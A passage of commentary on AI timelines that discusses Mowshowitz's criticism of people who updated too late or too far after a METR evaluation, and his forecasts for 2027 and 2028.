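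Whichever view is right, some early work would be wasted. If language models are a dead end, methods that depend on reading their written reasoning may not work on whatever replaces them. If language models lead to superintelligence in 2028, a 15-year research programme won't be finished by then, though AI systems might be able to continue it. Better security at AI companies and officials who understand the technology would be useful in nearly every case.

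### Updating too late, and too far

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz was impatient with people who shortened their timelines in November 2026. He asked whether they had really needed METR to visit Anthropic before believing what the companies had been saying about their own progress. He thought much of that shift should have come months earlier.

The complaint is only partly fair. AI companies benefit from sounding close to a breakthrough, and their leaders had often predicted progress too early, so it made sense to trust outside evaluators more. But people who already took the companies half seriously should have shifted their views part of the way before the report came out. A large jump in response to it suggests that many hadn't.

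Mowshowitz was just as critical of people who now treated 2027 as settled. He put the chance of a SAR that year below 50%, though not far below, and would have been surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. He wrote that a plan was bad if it assumed more time than that, or if it relied on everything happening in 2027 and had no fallback.
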